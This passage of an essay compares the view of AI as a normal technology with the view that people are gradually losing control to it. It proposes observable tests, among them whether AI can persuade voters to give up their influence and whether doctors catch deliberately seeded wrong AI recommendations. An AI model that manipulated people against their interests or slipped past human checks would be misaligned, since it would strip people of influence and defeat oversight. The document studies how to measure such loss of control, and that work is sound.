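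One letter is also weak evidence of how common the problem is. Suppose a well-run company has 1,000 employees, and each has a 1 in 500 chance of writing such a letter in a given year. The chance of at least one letter is 1 − (499/500)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 per cent. Details such as what the safety team advised on a particular date, who overruled it and why would be more informative than the letter's existence. Matching accounts from several employees who had not consulted each other would be more informative still.

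### Signs that would tell the two views apart

Many facts cited in this dispute fit both views. Rapid adoption would count against Narayanan and Kapoor's timetable, but people can adopt a machine quickly and still control it. A commenter in *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that Narayanan would change his assessment significantly if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026, but that is also mainly a test of speed.

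Narayanan and Kapoor make a more useful prediction in their essay, that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. If they are wrong, AI could talk voters into giving up their influence. In a fair test, people who were persuaded would have to lose something that matters to them. Narayanan and Kapoor do not count experiments in which people give a small bonus to charity, since people often do that anyway.

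Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring human influence itself, for example by tracking how much of the economy's output comes from AI and how much from human labour. A fall in labour's share would not be enough to prove them right, because people might keep their influence through votes and shares in companies. The two views differ more clearly on what happens next:

| What to watch | If AI is a normal technology | If people are gradually losing control |
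|---|---|---|
| People who lose their wages | They keep an income and political influence | Their influence falls along with their wages |
| Firms that pay for careful control | They keep their customers | They lose out to firms that drop it |
| Institutions whose AI does harm | They withdraw or redesign it | They keep it and add another system |
| People who check AI decisions | They still catch serious errors | They approve almost everything, errors included |

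Hospitals could start testing now whether doctors catch an AI system's mistakes. Suppose doctors approve 990 of the system's 1,000 recommendations. They may be approving them without checking, or the system may have been right 990 times. To find out, the hospital could add 50 wrong recommendations to the doctors' queue, with a safeguard to keep them from reaching patients. The doctors would still be in control if they stopped 45 of these, but not if they stopped only five. Repeating the test every year would show whether they were getting worse at catching mistakes.
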